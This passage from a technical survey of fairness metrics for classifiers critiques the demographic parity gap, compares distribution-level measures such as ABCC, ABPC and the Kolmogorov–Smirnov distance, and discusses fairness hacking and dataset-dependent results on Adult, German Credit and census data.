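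Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, found a similar effect with real data. They used Fairlearn to train four types of classifier to reduce the gap between men and women, on Boston mortgage records and on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records. They randomly split each dataset into training and test data ten times. The table gives the average gap over the ten splits, and the gaps on the split where logistic regression did best.

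| Classifier | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, one division | German Credit, average | German Credit, one division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.106 | 0.128 | 0.089 | 0.063 |
| Logistic regression | 0.201 | 0.067 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| Random forest | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.086 | 0.036 |
| Support vector machine | 0.090 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.050 |

On the mortgage data, logistic regression had about twice the average gap of the other classifiers, but it had the smallest gap on one division. The German Credit result is less striking because the four averages are nearly equal, but a researcher who reported only one division could still present a gap of 0.008 for a model that averages 0.092.

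Authors could prevent this by repeating their experiments and reporting the average. In the survey by Hort and colleagues, only 143 of the 324 papers with experiments stated how many data splits they used.

A small gap in repeated tests on one population does not guarantee a small gap on another. Black and colleagues also trained models on one part of Boston and applied them to another. The gap for logistic regression rose from 0.087 to 0.306. In that test and a similar one on census income data, all eight gaps grew. The ranking also changed on the income data, where the support vector machine went from the smallest gap of the four classifiers to the third smallest.

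These experiments are good evidence that searching for a small gap finds models whose gap is small only in the test data. They don't show that it also finds models that make unfair decisions even though their gap really is small. The best evidence for that comes from methods that train directly against a disparity, such as the one that favoured long hair. Showing that years of comparing published methods have had the same effect would be harder, because both the methods that did well and those that did badly would have to be re-tested on other measures of fairness. The third premise is therefore well supported for models whose small gap is due to luck, but only plausible for models whose gap really is small.

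### Results that depend on the dataset

If three-quarters of papers use Adult, its peculiarities can affect the whole field. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) examines the most important one, the decision to predict who earns more than $50,000. In 1994 that income was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. Models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups, but a standard logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, 92.7% for women and 91.4% for Black people.

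Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset from census records with exact incomes, which let them set the income cut-off anywhere from $6,000 to $70,000. They closed the gap with three methods: one that changes the data, one that constrains training and one that adjusts the finished model. Closing the gap reduced accuracy much more at a cut-off near $25,000, close to the median income, than at one near $50,000. A paper that uses only the standard version of Adult may therefore underestimate how much accuracy is lost by enforcing demographic parity at a cut-off closer to the median.

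When the researchers used constrained training to close the gap, the remaining violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the cut-off rose. The effect of the same fairness method also varied greatly between US states on newer census data.

Some datasets barely test a fairness method at all. In *FFB*, Han and colleagues trained ordinary models ten times on each dataset, with different divisions of the data:

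| Dataset and groups | Average gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.167 | 0.007 |
| German Credit, gender | 0.074 | 0.044 |
| Census employment, gender | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Census moves to a new address, race | 0.001 | 0.002 |

On the last two datasets, the original model already has almost no gap, so a fairness method has little to remove. On German Credit, the gap varies so much between divisions of the data that a method could easily appear to halve it by luck. Han and colleagues advise against using German Credit to assess fairness, but 30% of the papers in Hort and colleagues' survey did so.

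Even results on the same dataset may not be comparable, because researchers prepare the data differently. Han and colleagues found that published accuracy figures for Adult differed by up to 17 percentage points. When Kamiran and Calders closed most of the gap on Adult with preferential sampling, accuracy fell by less than two points. Differences in preparation can therefore hide the effect a comparison is meant to measure.

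### Results that depend on the comparison

The ranking of methods can also depend on how researchers measure disparity. Defrance and colleagues compared ten methods on predictions of public health insurance coverage. They calculated how far each group's rate was from the overall rate, as a proportion of the overall rate, and took the largest deviation. They applied this measure to both scores and yes-or-no decisions.

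Separate thresholds for each group did very well on decisions. With several sensitive attributes and a maximum deviation of 0.30, they gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for a model with no fairness method. Most other methods, including the score penalty Fairret KL, could not meet that limit at any setting.

When the limit applied to scores, the order reversed. For scores, Defrance and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scores higher than one who does not. Fairret KL had an AUROC of 81.2%, the same as the original model, while separate thresholds had only 68.0%, probably in part because thresholds produce decisions, which can rank people only as accepted or refused. The better method therefore depends on whether an organisation will use the scores or only the decisions.

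Cruz and Hardt identify two other ways to produce a misleading winner. One is to compare methods that allow different amounts of disparity, such as by taking M's accuracy from the top row of the table of imaginary methods and N's from the bottom row. The other is to build the methods on different underlying models. If a new method uses a powerful model and its rival uses a weak one, the new method may win because its model predicts better, but the win is wrongly attributed to its fairness technique.

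Cruz and Hardt invented a procedure called unprocessing to correct for this. It takes a model trained for fairness and gives each group whatever threshold makes the decisions most accurate, ignoring fairness. The result shows how good the underlying scores are. They trained 1,000 models on each of five census tasks, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They unprocessed all of them, picked the most accurate, and adjusted only its thresholds to reach each level of disparity. The adjusted model matched or beat every other model they had trained.

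They measured disparity by equalized odds, so the result does not show which method best closes the demographic parity gap. The two mistakes they corrected can affect a comparison by any metric.

Changing the metric is the most obvious way to change a result. In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) calculated 30 metrics on seven datasets and found that they often disagreed markedly. Many were near-duplicates, however. The 26 metrics for classifiers fell into seven clusters, and the four for datasets into three. Some metrics overlap by definition. For example, the difference between two groups in the share of repayers selected always equals the difference in the share of repayers refused, with the opposite sign. A paper can therefore report many metrics and still measure only one kind of fairness. Majumder and colleagues recommend deciding which kinds matter and testing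 one metric from each relevant cluster.

### Fairness hacking

A researcher can make these choices honestly, without noticing their effect, or dishonestly try many and report the best result. Meding and Hagendorff call the dishonest practice fairness hacking, after p-hacking, which means repeating a statistical analysis in different ways until something looks significant. P-hackers usually want a significant result, but a company accused of discrimination wants a nonsignificant one.

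Meding and Hagendorff describe two forms. In the first, someone keeps the metric fixed and changes which attributes they test. If they test enough attributes, some will appear to show bias by chance.

One demonstration used medical survey data with 134 yes-or-no attributes. The difference in selection rates by race was −8.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −11.8 to −5.0. Correcting for 134 tests widened the interval to between −14.6 and −2.2, which still excludes zero. The difference in equal opportunity was larger, at −12.1 points, but its corrected interval, from −33.4 to 9.3, includes zero. The correction protects against false alarms, but someone could also use it to hide a real disparity by testing many irrelevant attributes, which widens every interval and may make the disparity look statistically insignificant.

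In the second form, someone keeps the attribute fixed and changes the metric. For race in the medical data, four of 12 metrics indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. An engineer could support either conclusion by reporting only one metric.

The dispute over COMPAS shows how this can happen without bad faith. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white ones to get a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both claims could be true because overall rates of reoffending differed between the two groups. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of hacking.

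Researchers can even manipulate the result without changing the metric or the sensitive attribute. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, built models to predict public health insurance coverage, with race as the sensitive attribute. They combined nine design decisions, such as how to group ages and which type of model to use, in 61,440 ways. They then evaluated each model in 28 ways, varying whether they compared all racial groups or only white people with everyone else, whether they left out small groups, and which part of the population they tested.

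The metric was equalized odds difference, which runs from 0 for equal treatment to 1 for the greatest possible inequality. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 on the full test data with all groups included, but 0 under another evaluation.

Very small groups probably explain much of this range. The metric takes the largest difference between any two groups, and a group with only one or two people who have the outcome can easily have a rate of 0 or 1. The demographic parity gap should vary less because it uses everyone in each group, but the same choices would still affect it.

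The design decisions mattered too. Accuracy and fairness were only weakly related across the 61,440 models, so a developer could often find a model with a much better fairness score and similar accuracy. Developers can use this to build fairer models, but a search can also easily pick out models that score well only by chance.

### The case for a common metric

The obvious defence against selective reporting is a shared metric. If authors must report the demographic parity gap, they cannot quietly replace it with whichever of 12 metrics makes their method look best. Readers can also compare a new method with older ones without repeating every experiment. Over time, the results can show whether methods are improving, which is hard to see when papers use different metrics. Hort and colleagues list agreement on a common set of metrics as an open challenge. They also cite Sylvester and Raff's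 argument that considering an imperfect fairness criterion during development is better than considering none.

This is a good argument for having a standard, but not for making the gap that standard. Equal opportunity would make results just as comparable on datasets that record everyone's outcome. The gap's particular advantages are that auditors can calculate it without outcome data and that many published results already include it.

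Agreeing on a metric is not enough, since the 28 evaluations by Simson and colleagues all used the same one. A useful standard would also have to fix the groups, test population, data preparation and number of repetitions. The *FFB* benchmark does some of this by giving researchers shared code for preparing data and running methods.

Using more metrics seems to reduce the problem Goodhart's law describes, since a method that exploits the weakness of one metric may fail on another. But it also seems to make fairness hacking easier, since each extra metric gives authors another result to choose from. Authors can address both concerns by choosing a small set of metrics before they see any results and then reporting all of them. Meding and Hagendorff recommend justifying the choice of metrics in advance and publishing confidence intervals. Like Black and colleagues, they also recommend pre-registration,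 which means recording the planned tests before running them. Including the gap in the set would keep new results comparable with more than a decade of earlier work, but a small gap alone would no longer be enough for a method to rank first.

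## Equal averages, unequal score distributions

A model's demographic parity gap can be zero even when its scores depend on people's group. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han and colleagues warn that the gap could therefore mislead people who design fair models. They use small examples to illustrate that two groups can have the same average score without demographic parity, and that the thresholded gap changes whenever the threshold moves.

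### Two counterexamples

In an example that shows the problem with averages, group 0 has five people, four who score 0.4 and one who scores 0.9, while group 1 has six people who all score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the mean-score gap is zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, the model approves loans for one of the five people in group 0 and everyone in group 1, so the thresholded gap is 0.80. The single score of 0.9 raises group 0's average, but the other four people still fall below the threshold.

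To show the problem with thresholds, the paper gives one group scores of 0.35 and 0.55 and the other 0.45 and 0.65, with half of each group at each score. A threshold of 0.5 selects half of each group, so the gap is zero. A threshold of 0.6 selects nobody from the lower-scoring group and half of the other, so the gap is 0.5. The paper incorrectly reports the second gap as 0.67.

The mean-score gap for these shifted scores is 0.10, so checking both versions of the gap would reveal a problem in both examples. But both versions can be zero at once. Suppose half of group A scores 0.1 and half 0.9, while half of group B scores 0.4 and half 0.6. Both groups average 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 selects half of each. If the bank changes its threshold to 0.3 or 0.7, it still lends to half of A, but it lends to all of B at 0.3 and none of B at 0.7.

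Scores like these could arise when a bank knows less about the applicants in B. A calibrated model with little information about a group's members gives them all scores close to the group's base rate, while a model with plenty of information can give scores closer to 0 and 1.

### Strong demographic parity

Strong demographic parity rules out all three cases because it requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues introduced the term in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019). They also made both of Han and colleagues' complaints first, pointing out that parity at one threshold does not imply parity at another, and that researchers often settle for equal average scores because independence is hard to impose on decisions.

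Jiang and colleagues also proposed measuring violations by the thresholded gap that the bank should expect if it picked its threshold at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. With more than two groups, they add up the expected gaps for the different pairs. The measure is zero only if the groups' score distributions match.

Han and colleagues' own replacements compare the distributions as areas between curves. A density curve is a smoothed histogram with a total area of 1. If f stands for a group's density curve and F for its cumulative score curve, the measures are:

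ABPC = ∫ |f_A(x) − f_B(x)| dx, for x from 0 to 1

ABCC = ∫ |F_A(x) − F_B(x)| dx, for x from 0 to 1

ABPC stands for "area between probability density function curves" and ABCC for "area between cumulative density function curves". ABPC ranges from 0 to 2 and ABCC from 0 to 1. Each is zero exactly when strong demographic parity holds, whereas the ordinary gap can be zero even when it does not.

ABCC is the thresholded gap averaged over all thresholds, so for two groups it equals the quantity Jiang and colleagues published in 2019. Han and colleagues' contribution was to propose it as a replacement for the standard metric and to re-test existing methods with it.

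### What the areas mean

Jiang and colleagues proved that the averaged gap equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. In the equal-averages example, four-fifths of group 0's scores must move up by 0.1 and one-fifth must move down by 0.4, so the distance is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is also the ABCC. The mean-score gap is zero because the upward and downward moves cancel.

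The same proof gives ABCC a practical meaning. If the bank moved group 0's scores in this way and then picked a threshold at random, it would change its decision for 16% of the group on average.

ABPC measures how well someone can guess a person's group from their score alone. Half of ABPC is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how little two distributions overlap. If the groups are the same size, the best possible guess is right with probability ½ + ABPC/4, which rises from ½ (chance) when ABPC is 0 to 1 when ABPC is 2.

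Another measure is the largest thresholded gap at any threshold, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) uses it both to define demographic parity and to measure violations of it. The table shows all of these measures for the three examples so far and for a model that gives everyone in one group 0.51 and everyone in the other 0.49.

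| Scores in one group | Scores in the other | Mean-score gap | Gap at 0.5 | ABCC | Largest gap | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (four people), 0.9 (one) | 0.5 (six people) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 0.35, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.65 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 2 |

The measures always fall in the same order:

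mean-score gap ≤ ABCC ≤ largest gap ≤ ABPC ÷ 2

The average gap over all thresholds cannot exceed the largest gap at any one threshold. The largest gap cannot exceed ABPC, because it compares only the shares of each group scoring above a cutoff, while ABPC accounts for differences over any set of scores. If ABPC is small, every measure to its left must therefore be small too, but the mean-score gap can be small while the other measures are large.

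ABPC is 2 in every row because no score occurs in both groups. It shows that the scores differ but not how far apart they are. ABCC has the opposite weakness because it depends on the scale of the scores. If a bank halved every score and its threshold, it would make the same loans, but ABCC would fall by half. ABPC and the largest gap would stay the same.

### Moving two groups to one distribution

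Strong demographic parity does not specify which distribution the groups should share. Jiang and colleagues choose the one that changes the fewest decisions on average over all thresholds. With two groups of unequal size, this is the majority's existing distribution. Moving a person's score by a given amount changes the same number of decisions on average in either group, so moving only the smaller group's scores changes the fewest overall. Lei and colleagues later described the same tilt towards the majority in methods that close the ordinary demographic parity gap.

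Chzhen and colleagues predict quantities such as salaries and minimise the squared change in the predictions, so one large change counts more than two moderate ones. Their solution gives people of the same rank within their groups the same prediction, which is the average of the groups' original predictions at that rank, weighted by population share. Suppose the median candidate would earn $50,000 in a group that makes up 80% of the population and $40,000 in the other. Both would then be offered 0.8 × $50,000 + 0.2 × $40,000 = $48,000, so the majority's salaries also change, but by less.

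In one test, Chzhen and colleagues predicted grade averages in a US survey of young people, with race as the sensitive attribute. An ordinary linear model's largest gap was 0.73, which means that at some cutoff, the share of people predicted to score above it differed between the two groups by 73 percentage points. An existing fairness method lowered the gap to 0.50 and barely affected the prediction error. Their own method lowered it to 0.09, but its squared error was about 30% higher than the existing method's.

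### Estimating the measures from data

ABCC is easy to calculate from a sample. An analyst sorts the scores, draws each group's cumulative curve as a staircase, and adds up the areas of the rectangles between the two curves.

ABPC needs smoothing because hardly any two people in a finite sample have exactly the same score. Comparing the raw scores would therefore give an ABPC near 2 even for two random halves of one group. Han and colleagues estimate the density curves by replacing each score with a small bump and adding up the bumps. The width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, can largely determine the ABPC. The table shows the bandwidth's effect for the model that gives one group 0.51 and the other 0.49, using bell curves as the bumps.

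| Bandwidth (standard deviation of each bump) | ABPC |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.91 |
| 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 |

The groups look almost entirely separate with a narrow bandwidth and nearly identical with a wide one. ABPC values from papers that use different bandwidths are therefore not comparable. The bandwidth matters less with real scores, which are more spread out, but it still affects the result.

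Like the absolute gap, all of these measures are biased upward, because chance differences between samples cannot cancel out. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have the same true distribution, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Standard large-sample formulas give an average ABCC of about 0.014 and an average largest gap of nearly 0.04, although the true value of both is zero. The largest gap is more biased because it is measured at the threshold where the samples happen to differ most.

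### Re-testing existing methods

Han and colleagues used the new metrics to re-evaluate three kinds of model: an ordinary neural network, one with a penalty on the mean-score gap, and one trained against an adversary. Their datasets included Adult, KDD Census (a larger set of US census records, also used to predict income) and CelebA (celebrity photographs). They trained each model ten times and reported averages. The table gives the results for men and women in Adult, multiplied by 100, so the maximum for ABPC is 200.

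| | Ordinary training | Penalty on the mean-score gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-score gap | 25.9 | 1.3 | 95% |
| Thresholded gap | 21.8 | 15.6 | 28% |
| ABPC | 98.6 | 80.6 | 18% |

The penalty almost eliminated the mean-score gap it targeted, but most of the difference in decisions remained, and the shares of men and women the model selected still differed by almost 16 percentage points. Reporting only the mean-score gap would have made the model look close to parity. This result is the strongest evidence in the paper because it shows that the equal-averages problem occurs with a common method on the field's most popular dataset.

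The fall in ABPC looks even less impressive when expressed as the accuracy of guessing a person's sex from their score. With equal numbers of men and women, the best guess would be right about 75% of the time for the ordinary model and 70% for the penalised one. These figures depend on the bandwidth, however, and a guess can succeed because of small score differences that never affect a loan.

The same penalty had milder effects in a later experiment. In *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, Jin, Li and Feng (2024) trained networks on Adult with penalties on different measures. For each method, they chose the fairest model that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's average precision on validation data. Average precision summarises how well the scores rank high earners above everyone else. The table gives test results, multiplied by 100.

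| Training | Average precision | ABCC | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.8 | 18.9 | 36.6 |
| Penalty on the mean-score gap | 75.0 | 9.0 | 22.4 |
| Penalty on ABCC | 74.2 | 7.8 | 21.2 |
| Penalty on the largest gap | 73.9 | 6.1 | 11.5 |

Here the mean-score penalty cut ABCC by more than half, and the ABCC penalty reduced it only slightly further. On records of a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, the two penalties performed about equally, with an ABCC of 2.1 for the mean-score penalty and 2.2 for the ABCC penalty. The ABCC penalty did clearly better on a task that used celebrity photographs, where it brought ABCC to 15.7, compared with 21.3 for the mean-score penalty and 37.2 for ordinary training.

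Two groups can have the same average score but different score distributions, so a mean-score gap of zero doesn't establish parity. The gap is still usable as a training target because reducing it usually brings the distributions closer together.

Jin and colleagues' paper also shows how easily the two versions of the gap get mixed up. It defines ΔDP as the difference in average scores, but reports a ΔDP of 19.7 and an ABCC of 18.9 for the ordinary model on Adult. The mean-score gap cannot exceed ABCC, so the ΔDP column must contain a different measure, most likely the thresholded gap.

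### One score for everyone

In Han and colleagues' re-test, the adversarial models were 76.3% accurate on Adult and about 93.7% accurate on KDD Census. But most people in these datasets have low incomes, so a model can be right most of the time by predicting a low income for everyone.

Predicting "low income" for everyone is correct for most people in the Adult and KDD Census datasets. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports 3.03 low earners for every high earner in its cleaned version of Adult, so this prediction is right for 3.03 ÷ 4.03 = 75.2% of people. For KDD Census, the ratio is 15.3 to 1, which gives 93.9%. The slightly different version of KDD Census in the *FFB* benchmark (Han and colleagues) gives 93.7%.

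| | Adult | KDD Census |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting a low income | 75.2% | 93.7% to 93.9% |
| Adversarial model in *Retiring ΔDP* | 76.3% | about 93.7% |
| Ordinary model in *FFB* | 85.4% | 94.9% |

The adversarial model was about one point more accurate than a constant prediction on Adult and no more accurate on KDD Census. By this measure, it had lost nearly all its ability to predict, whatever its gaps were.

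A constant prediction gets a perfect result on every measure in this section. If a model gives everyone a score of 0.24, both groups average 0.24, and every threshold selects either everyone or nobody. The groups' density curves coincide, as do their cumulative curves, so ABPC, ABCC and the largest gap are all zero. This happens because the score doesn't depend on anything about a person, including their group. Giving people random scores has the same effect in a large population.

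A constant prediction satisfies demographic parity, so a measure of demographic parity should give it a good result. It also satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, because it treats repayers in both groups alike and non-repayers in both groups alike. The measures are therefore not faulty, but it is a mistake to treat a low value on these measures as an achievement without checking what the model can still predict.

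Accuracy is a poor check when one outcome is rare. On KDD Census, the ordinary model in *FFB* was little more than a percentage point more accurate than a constant prediction. But its AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank people, was 94%, compared with 50% for a constant prediction. AUROC therefore reveals a collapsed model even when its accuracy is high.

The settings probably caused the collapse, rather than anything inherent in adversarial training. Jin and colleagues' adversarial model lowered ABCC on Adult from 18.9 to 13.0 while keeping an average precision of 76.5, almost the same as the ordinary model's 76.8. A constant prediction would have an average precision of about 25. Jin and colleagues considered only models that kept at least 95% of the original precision, which ruled out such a collapse in advance.

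The adversarial models in *Retiring ΔDP* had a surprisingly high ABPC for men and women on Adult. It averaged 87.9 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 43.2, compared with 80.6 for the penalised model. One possible reason is that scores can bunch tightly around one value but still differ slightly between groups, such as 0.51 for one and 0.49 for the other. ABPC can then be large or small depending on the bandwidth, even if the model gives everyone almost the same score.

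### Which thresholds matter

Han and colleagues grant that if the threshold is fixed, a thresholded gap of zero is exactly demographic parity for the resulting decisions. A bank that always uses a lending threshold of 0.5 and selects half of each group satisfies demographic parity, even if the groups' score distributions differ. Han and colleagues' objection to thresholds therefore concerns parity of the scores, and it matters only if someone uses the scores for something other than applying that threshold.

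Scores are often used for more than decisions at one fixed threshold. A lender may raise its threshold when defaults become more expensive, set interest rates from the scores, or pass the scores to someone who uses a different cutoff. *Decision-centric fairness* (De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that decide continuously while their budgets change, as when a telephone company offers discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. If the company makes all the decisions together, it can give each group its own threshold and match the groups' offer rates exactly. If customers arrive one at a time and the budget keeps changing, it would need new group thresholds after each change, and retraining the model instead may cost too much.

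But De Vos and colleagues also consider ABPC and ABCC too rigid, because both measures include thresholds that nobody would use. A company that can afford discounts only for customers with scores above 0.7 has no reason to care whether the score distributions of men and women differ between 0.1 and 0.2. Forcing those scores to match can make the predictions worse without changing who gets a discount.

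ABCC can also hide a disparity. It is only 0.02 for the model with scores of 0.51 and 0.49, because the groups differ only at thresholds between those two scores. But if the bank's threshold is 0.5, it lends to everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The demographic parity gap at that threshold is 1, the largest possible, which correctly reflects the bank's decisions. ABCC is badly misleading for this bank because it averages over all possible thresholds.

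De Vos and colleagues propose calculating the areas only within a decision region, which runs from the lowest threshold the company might use up to 1. This excludes irrelevant thresholds but does not fully solve the problem. If the region starts at 0.5, the two groups differ within it only between 0.5 and 0.51, and the restricted ABCC is 0.01.

A more direct solution is to weight each threshold by the probability w(t) that the bank will use it:

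expected gap = ∫ w(t) |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt

The expected gap equals ABCC if every threshold is equally likely, and the ordinary thresholded gap if the bank always uses one threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.52, the expected gap for scores of 0.51 and 0.49 is 0.5, because half of those thresholds separate the groups completely. The choice between the thresholded gap and ABCC therefore depends on how the bank will use its model.

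De Vos and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on only the highest scores in each group (the decision region) and compared them with models penalized on the whole distribution. They used two customer datasets and the Adult dataset, and added bias to one of the customer datasets by changing some of one group's recorded outcomes. The restricted penalty gave better combinations of fairness and predictive performance within the decision region. The two penalties performed about equally when little bias was added, and the restricted penalty's advantage grew with more bias and a smaller region.

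The test favours the restricted penalty because it measures fairness and performance only in the region that penalty targets. This is reasonable for a company that knows its thresholds will stay in that region, but the test provides no evidence about what happens if the company later doubles its budget and starts using scores it had ignored.

De Vos and colleagues prefer ABCC to ABPC for this purpose. Suppose one group has more people than the other with scores around 0.9 and fewer around 0.85. Only a threshold between those scores would reveal the difference. If the shortfall is around 0.75 instead, a wider range of thresholds would reveal it. ABCC is larger in the second case, as it should be, while ABPC is the same in both.

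### The worst threshold

Jin and colleagues have another reason for thinking ABCC hides too much. They compared two models trained on the Adult dataset, one with an existing method called FairMixup and one with their own.

| | ABCC | Largest gap at any threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FairMixup | 0.066 | 0.240 |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 0.072 | 0.136 |

FairMixup is slightly fairer by ABCC, but its gap at the worst threshold is 24 points, compared with less than 14 for the other model. When nobody knows which threshold an organisation will use, the largest gap sets an upper limit on the gap that could result, which an average does not.

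The largest gap is also easily distorted. On the Portuguese bank data, one model's largest gap was 0.118, mainly because many people had scores around 0.02, where a tiny change in the threshold moves a large part of the population across it. Hardly any bank would set its threshold there. Jin and colleagues therefore define a smoothed version, MCDP. For each score, it takes the smallest gap within ε on either side, then reports the largest of these values, so a gap counts only if it persists over a band 2ε wide.

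The smoothing can itself hide a large gap that covers only a narrow range of scores. If everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other scores 0.49, the gap is 1 over a band 0.02 wide. MCDP is 1 with ε at 0.005 but zero with ε at 0.02. Jin and colleagues found that the ranking of existing methods also changed with ε, and they recommend reporting results for several values of ε. An organisation that knows its threshold can more simply report the gap at that threshold and at a few others nearby.

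### Use of the new measures since 2023

Some researchers have adopted ABCC, usually alongside the gap. In *FFB*, Han and colleagues reported both for their ordinary models:

| Dataset and groups | Thresholded gap | Standard deviation | ABCC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.167 | 0.007 | 0.184 | 0.007 |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.134 | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.011 |
| Bank marketing, age | 0.109 | 0.043 | 0.106 | 0.016 |
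| German Credit, gender | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| KDD Census, gender | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.052 | 0.004 |

These results suggest that a good result is harder to get by luck with ABCC than with the thresholded gap, a practical advantage that has little to do with the counterexamples. On three of the five datasets, ABCC varied much less between splits of the data, even relative to its size. The thresholded gap jumps whenever people near the threshold cross it, while ABCC changes only slightly when their scores change slightly.

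The choice of measure also changes which datasets look unequal. The disparity in COMPAS is almost four times that in KDD Census when measured by the thresholded gap, but nearly the same when measured by ABCC. This is probably because many COMPAS predictions lie close to 0.5, so a small difference in scores produces a large difference in decisions. A court that acts on those decisions should still care about the thresholded gap.

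*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* lists demographic parity, equal opportunity and ABCC among its metrics, and describes ABCC as a precise measure of violations across the whole distribution. Other papers build on the older ideas. *AdapFair* (2024), which changes the input data, adopts strong demographic parity and the Wasserstein distance because a threshold that gives parity on one dataset may not do so on another. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) relaxes Jiang and colleagues' condition, on the grounds that a useful model can almost never satisfy it exactly.

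*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) measures demographic parity in three ways at once. It trains a second model, called an inspector, to guess people's group from the scores, and also reports the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the Wasserstein distance. For income predictions, all three put the pairs of groups in the same order:

| Groups compared | Inspector's AUROC | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein |
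|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Other | 0.709 | 0.338 | 0.256 |
| White and Other | 0.675 | 0.282 | 0.209 |
| Other and Black | 0.628 | 0.216 | 0.143 |

The paper labels the Kolmogorov–Smirnov figures as p-values, but they are probably distances, because they rise as the groups become easier to tell apart, whereas p-values should fall. The agreement between the columns suggests that the choice of distribution-level measure matters little when disparities are large and consistent.

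*Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves that the ordinary gap is a special case of the Wasserstein distance. If the outcomes are only 0 and 1, turning one group's decisions into the other's means changing a share of them equal to the difference in selection rates, each by a distance of 1. Applying ABCC to decisions instead of scores therefore gives the thresholded gap.

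Despite these limitations, Fairlearn's standard demographic parity function still returns the thresholded gap. The library's user guide explains that for continuous predictions, demographic parity requires each group to have the same share of predictions above every cutoff. It also offers a comparison of average predictions as another way to think about the condition, but the equal-averages example shows that groups can have the same average without meeting it.

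Some researchers set a stricter standard for measuring unfairness in data but still use the gap for models. Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, require any measure of unfairness in data to be zero if and only if the data meet every fairness criterion. One of their measures uses total variation distance, which also underlies ABPC. Yet they report the demographic parity gap for models trained on Adult.

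## Equal selection rates and the people selected

Demographic parity concerns how many people in each group get a loan, not which people. Suppose the bank with 100 loans closes its gap by making 50 in each group. In group A, it lends to the 50 best applicants, all of whom repay. In group B, it could also lend to the 50 best, meaning the 40 who would repay and 10 who would not, or it could choose 50 applicants at random.

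| | 50 best in B | 50 random people in B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 0 | 0 |
| Creditworthy applicants in A who get a loan | 50 of 60 (83%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| Creditworthy applicants in B who get a loan | 40 of 40 (100%) | about 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Loans in B that end in default | 10 | about 30 |
| Mistaken decisions in both groups | 20 | about 60 |

Both policies satisfy demographic parity exactly, so even a better measure of parity in the bank's decisions could not distinguish them. Equal opportunity compares how many of each group's creditworthy applicants get loans, and the two policies differ on that.

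### Poor selection in one group

Dwork and colleagues warn of what they call a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which someone deliberately selects unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against the group later. If the bank lends to random people in B, all of its borrowers in A repay but only about 40% of those in B do. It could then present this record as proof that B is a bad risk. The comparison is misleading because it sets the best applicants in A against typical applicants in B. Across all applicants, the repayment rate is 60% in A and 40% in B, and 80% of the 50 best applicants in B would have repaid. Dwork and colleagues mention a milder version in hiring, where some firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones.

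Hardt and colleagues point out that poor selection can also arise without bad intent, when a model has little or no training data about one group. Such a model can hardly tell B's applicants apart, so its 50 highest scorers in B are not much better than 50 B applicants chosen at random. This is the first of their two objections to demographic parity. The second, described above, is that parity rules out the perfect predictor.

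Ignoring group membership can also lead to selecting the wrong people from a group, even when selection rates are equal. Dwork and colleagues imagine a culture that steers its most talented students towards science and engineering, while the rest of society steers its own towards finance. An organisation that looks for talent among economics students could hire from both groups at equal rates and still miss the most talented students in the first.

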